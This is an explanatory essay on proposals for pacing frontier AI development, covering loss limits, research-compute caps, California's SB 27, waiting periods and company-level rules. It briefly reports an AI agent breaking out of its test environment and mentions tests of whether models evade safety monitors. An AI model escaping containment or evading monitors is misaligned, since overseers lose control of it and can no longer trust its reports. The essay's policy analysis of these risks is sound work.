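Some safety research also makes AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew partly out of work on making AI do what people want. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. MIRI's definition could easily have covered that research, because the method made a general-purpose model much more useful without more pretraining.

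The office in charge of MIRI's restrictions could allow such projects under supervision. It would have to judge each one before anyone knew the result, and officials who feared a catastrophe would have good reason to refuse. Secrecy would also leave fewer outsiders able to find mistakes in a company's safety claims. Plan A has a clear advantage here because any researcher could examine frontier developers' methods.

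Under MIRI's agreement, researchers could still study existing models, so much of today's safety work could continue. Preparing for a different kind of AI would be harder. Byrnes, for example, wants to find out how to give a brain-like AI something similar to human kindness. That requires understanding in detail how such an AI would learn, which someone would also need to understand to build one.

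## Could limits be set on something other than compute or research topics?

A compute cap doesn't account for better methods, and a research ban works only if officials can recognise a dangerous method in advance. In late 2026, AI companies, researchers and lawmakers proposed limits meant to avoid both problems. Some would apply to how capable a model is, some to how a company does its research, and some to any company above a certain size. These limits could slow the largest companies wherever their progress came from. They would do little about a small group that found a new kind of AI and needed few chips to train it.

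### A limit on pretraining loss

When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record in November 2026, he proposed that developers use it to set "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity is pretraining loss on a different scale. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete goal.

Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit covers every improvement in pretraining. Suppose a better architecture or dataset lets a company reach a given loss with half the compute. Under a compute cap, the company can use the other half to train a stronger model, whereas a loss limit makes it stop at the same loss, so it only saves money. Developers track the loss during training, so they would know when to stop.

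Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledged. Companies' figures are hard to compare, a loss figure doesn't show what a model can do, it leaves out everything after pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. The comparison problem looks fairly easy to fix, because an outside body could test every company's models on the same text.

On 4 December Kaplan replied that a loss limit has three drawbacks. The most important is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports his figures in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, with scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.902, and scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89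 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Companies can also change the figure through how they train a model or format the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z no chance of appearing has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, though it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to find subtler ones, or train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

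Cheating is harder to define. A company might have good reasons to stop training its models to predict the next token and instead train them to fill in missing ones, as text diffusion models do. The new models' losses would then be hard to compare with those of the old ones.

The remaining drawback Kaplan lists is that a loss limit could make AI less safe. A company that can't improve its pretrained models might choose smaller ones and train them much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which can weaken the good habits that models learn from human text. Such training might also get around the limit. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter AIs despite the limit.

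A loss limit would stop a very large pretraining run and catch a better pretraining method, but miss a better method of reinforcement learning. It also wouldn't apply to a system that learns without predicting text, such as LeCun's world models or the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects.

### Limits on ability and risk

Kaplan supports sharing loss data but would also track other things. According to Faisal, Kaplan proposes a score for the finished model (such as the Epoch Capabilities Index), tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that the public can't use.

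Tests of the finished model would catch the effects of both more compute and a new training method. They would also work on an unfamiliar architecture, as long as it could attempt the tasks. But a model has to be built before it can be tested. Regular tests during training would give some warning if ability rose gradually, but a system of the kind Byrnes describes might go from useless to superhuman between two tests.

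The effect of AI on research is especially hard to measure. METR could give only a rough estimate, even with access to Anthropic's internal data. A company could easily dispute a limit based on such an estimate.

Two OpenAI leaders, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November and called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but before passing each one, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

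Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". It is an odd choice for a limit set relative to human ability, because by 2022 even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word, which is what perplexity measures. A model's perplexity therefore doesn't show how far it exceeds people at anything else.

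Their post also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Several speakers at a conference in October raised the idea of a cap on intelligence. Newton (2026) wrote afterwards in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that the means to enforce a cap didn't exist, and that no single company or country could impose one. OpenAI's experience shows why it wants shared rules. The company says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of its test environment, and that the pause put it at a disadvantage to its competitors.

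A government could also limit the risk itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the law sets a maximum. A company would then have a reason to choose a safer design even if that design were ten times less efficient. In principle, this would cover every source of progress at the companies it applied to. But their example maximum of 1% a month amounts to about 11% a year, and nobody can estimate such a risk precisely. They admit that the system would depend on subjective judgement, which makes it vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

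### Capping the share of compute used for research

To improve their models, companies need computing power for experiments, training runs and AI agents that help with the research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A, would cap the combined share of a company's compute that goes to these uses. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, it would spend 19% on making AI more capable and 51% on serving customers, leaving more for safety research and detecting misuse.

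The company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took and whether the results fed into training. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. An independent auditor would verify the totals before the company published them. Larsen and Dean would count a safety project as capabilities research if it also made AI more capable, but they concede that many cases would be unclear.

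They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Any such estimate depends on assumptions about how much research AI companies do now, how much progress depends on compute, and how soon the explosion would otherwise come. Greenblatt's formula roughly shows how much these assumptions matter. In it, progress is proportional to L^0.55 × R^0.45, where L is research labour and R is research compute. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% would leave it with 23% of its original compute. Progress would then continue at about half its former speed if labour stayed the same, but at only 23% if AI did all the labour and ran on the same chips.

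At half speed, an explosion one year away would take two years, which matches the estimate. If it were six months away, the same cap would add only six months. Larsen and Dean don't think an extra year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use that year to establish something more lasting, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also does not limit the amount. If a company's total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, 15% of it would, after about 19 months, be as much as 64% was at the start. The company would still have less research compute than it would without the cap, but it would have a strong reason to buy more chips.

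Very large training runs would remain possible too. At full speed, 15% of the largest known data centre could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The run would use up that site's research allowance, leaving nothing for experiments. The cap would therefore slow the search for methods that take many large experiments to find, but would barely affect methods that take as little compute to test as the transformer did.

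In August Lifland and colleagues suggested setting minimum shares of compute instead, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. Since rivals could read the results, a company would gain little from secretly using safety research to improve its models, so auditors would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety. The drawback is that publication would also make the results available to everyone else.

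Like a loss limit, a cap on research compute would create an overhang. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies could move the chips back to research as soon as the cap ended.

### California's SB 27

A California bill would put a research cap into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors include state Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

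*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) says the bill targets five companies.

From 1 April 2027, these companies could use only a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier research. They would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a new model's parameters before using it to automate that research. In the meantime they could test the model, train it further, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The bill doesn't yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

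From July 2027 the state's emergency services office could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. This power could matter more than the cap, because the office could respond to a new method that sped up progress without more compute.

The office would rely on companies' regular reports on their models' abilities, their compute use, and how much AI helps their staff. But independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not do its own audits before then. Each company could also choose how to count its computing operations, and might pick the method that made its research share look smallest.

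Lifland and colleagues think the most serious loophole is the exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that has to wait before using its newest large model could train a smaller one and use that immediately. They think methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to outperform the older, larger models the company is allowed to use.

That would take very fast progress if the older models were much larger. A model just under the threshold would have to use its compute ten times as efficiently to match one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. This would take about ten months at Scher's catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, or about two years at threefold a year. If the older model took only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, matching it would take three months at the faster rate and a little under eight months at the slower one. The exemption therefore matters most if companies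 can build strong models with only slightly more compute than the threshold. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

They support the bill anyway, and have advised one of its sponsors. They say it might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically", but worry that it would start too late, since they forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses the bill, but says he wouldn't have a year earlier, because he would have feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively.

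Congress could still block state laws on AI-model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a draft federal law, not yet introduced, that would override them for three years.

### Making companies wait

SB 27's waiting period resembles a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own frontier models, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The company also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lifland and colleagues suggested a wait of perhaps nine months.

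The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 19 points a year, and reports from Anthropic's staff imply that each point makes them about 9% more productive. The table uses these two figures to estimate what a company would lose from each wait.

| Wait | How far the permitted model trails the newest one | Lost staff productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.7 points | 6% |
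| 60 to 90 days | 3 to 5 points | 24% to 33% |
| Nine months | 14 points | 71% |

These figures are rough and probably too high, because staff seem to overestimate how much AI helps them. They still suggest that Anthropic's 14-day wait does little to slow research, though it gives the company time to look for problems before a new model starts to influence its successor.

Making each generation of AI wait before it could help build the next would matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. With a 90-day wait, there could be only about four generations a year, however fast the AIs worked. Lifland and colleagues therefore want a wait as well as a cap on research compute. The cap would slow companies down immediately.

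The wait would apply whatever training method or architecture the company used, but it wouldn't stop the company from doing a large training run or selling the result. It could have an unintended effect on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Under SB 27, the waiting period starts again whenever the model's parameters change, so a company could never use a constantly changing model above the threshold to automate its research.

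Sam Altman considers a wait less important than limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself. The Newsweek article *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as unsure that "nothing goes wrong for people" if a company allows full self-improvement. His view is reasonable, because a wait makes each step take longer but doesn't limit how much more capable the next model can be.

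### Rules for companies instead of models

In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should regulate large AI companies instead of particular models. The rules might apply to a company once its annual spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount. They estimate that only five to ten American companies work at the frontier. American law already regulates banks and insurers in a similar way, because their risky products change too quickly for separate rules on each one.

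Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That month OpenAI released its first reasoning models, including o1-mini, which was almost certainly far below the threshold but beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics. A rule triggered by OpenAI's spending would have covered o1-mini.

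Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a case that legal thresholds for models would handle badly. Suppose a developer uses a large, regulated model to find a more efficient architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Officials would have to decide whether the new model counts as a product of the old one, and whether it would still count if people did much of the work. They wouldn't need to decide this if the law covered the company rather than individual models.

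The rules could also cover things that aren't properties of a model, such as how a company protects its secret algorithms or prevents employees from sabotaging safety systems. But a spending threshold determines only which companies are regulated, not how strictly. A company above the threshold might only have to publish reports, or it might have to obey a cap as strict as MIRI's. The threshold would therefore bring most organisations able to afford a large training run under the rules, along with their new training methods, but stopping the runs or the methods would require further limits.

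SB 27 uses both kinds of trigger, so a company could spend billions on a new kind of AI and still be exempt if it had never trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Improvements made after a model's release

Rules for AI companies can't control everything other people do with a released model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Software around a model can also improve its performance. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw. Outside teams have since built systems that look for flaws, often at low cost, and once someone publishes the design, others can copy it.

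A loss limit would miss all of these gains. Tests before release would catch some of them, but a developer can't try every tool and program that its customers might use. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with a given amount of time and money could get a model to do, instead of trying to find the most it could ever do. They would keep rules for models but add others for companies, AI agents, software built on models, and the cloud services that run models. They also want society to become better able to withstand harm from AI, which would help no matter who had built the AI.

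Cloud providers might notice a customer using thousands of chips for a long training run. They would be much less likely to recognise a new training method among many small jobs, and they couldn't see a group working on its own machines.

### A small group with few chips

Sixteen H100s, MIRI's limit for unmonitored hardware, cost about $500,000. SB 27 would apply at about $1 billion in annual research spending, 2,000 times as much. A law could set a lower threshold, but one low enough to catch a group with 16 chips would also cover many universities and ordinary startups. The regulator would then have to watch thousands of organisations and could not tell from their spending which had found something dangerous.

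Some of these limits could even help such a group. Lifland and colleagues note that startups could use a large company's newest model for AI research while the company itself was still waiting to use it. They worry that the company would get the results back. But a startup with its own idea for a new kind of AI could keep the results for itself, and for a few months it would have better AI assistance than the researchers who built the model.

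A rule could forbid customers from using new models for AI research during the wait, and the companies providing the models could monitor use for violations. The companies would have to distinguish research on a new architecture from ordinary programming, which is difficult when the experiments are small. A group could also avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own chips, though that model would be some months behind the best.
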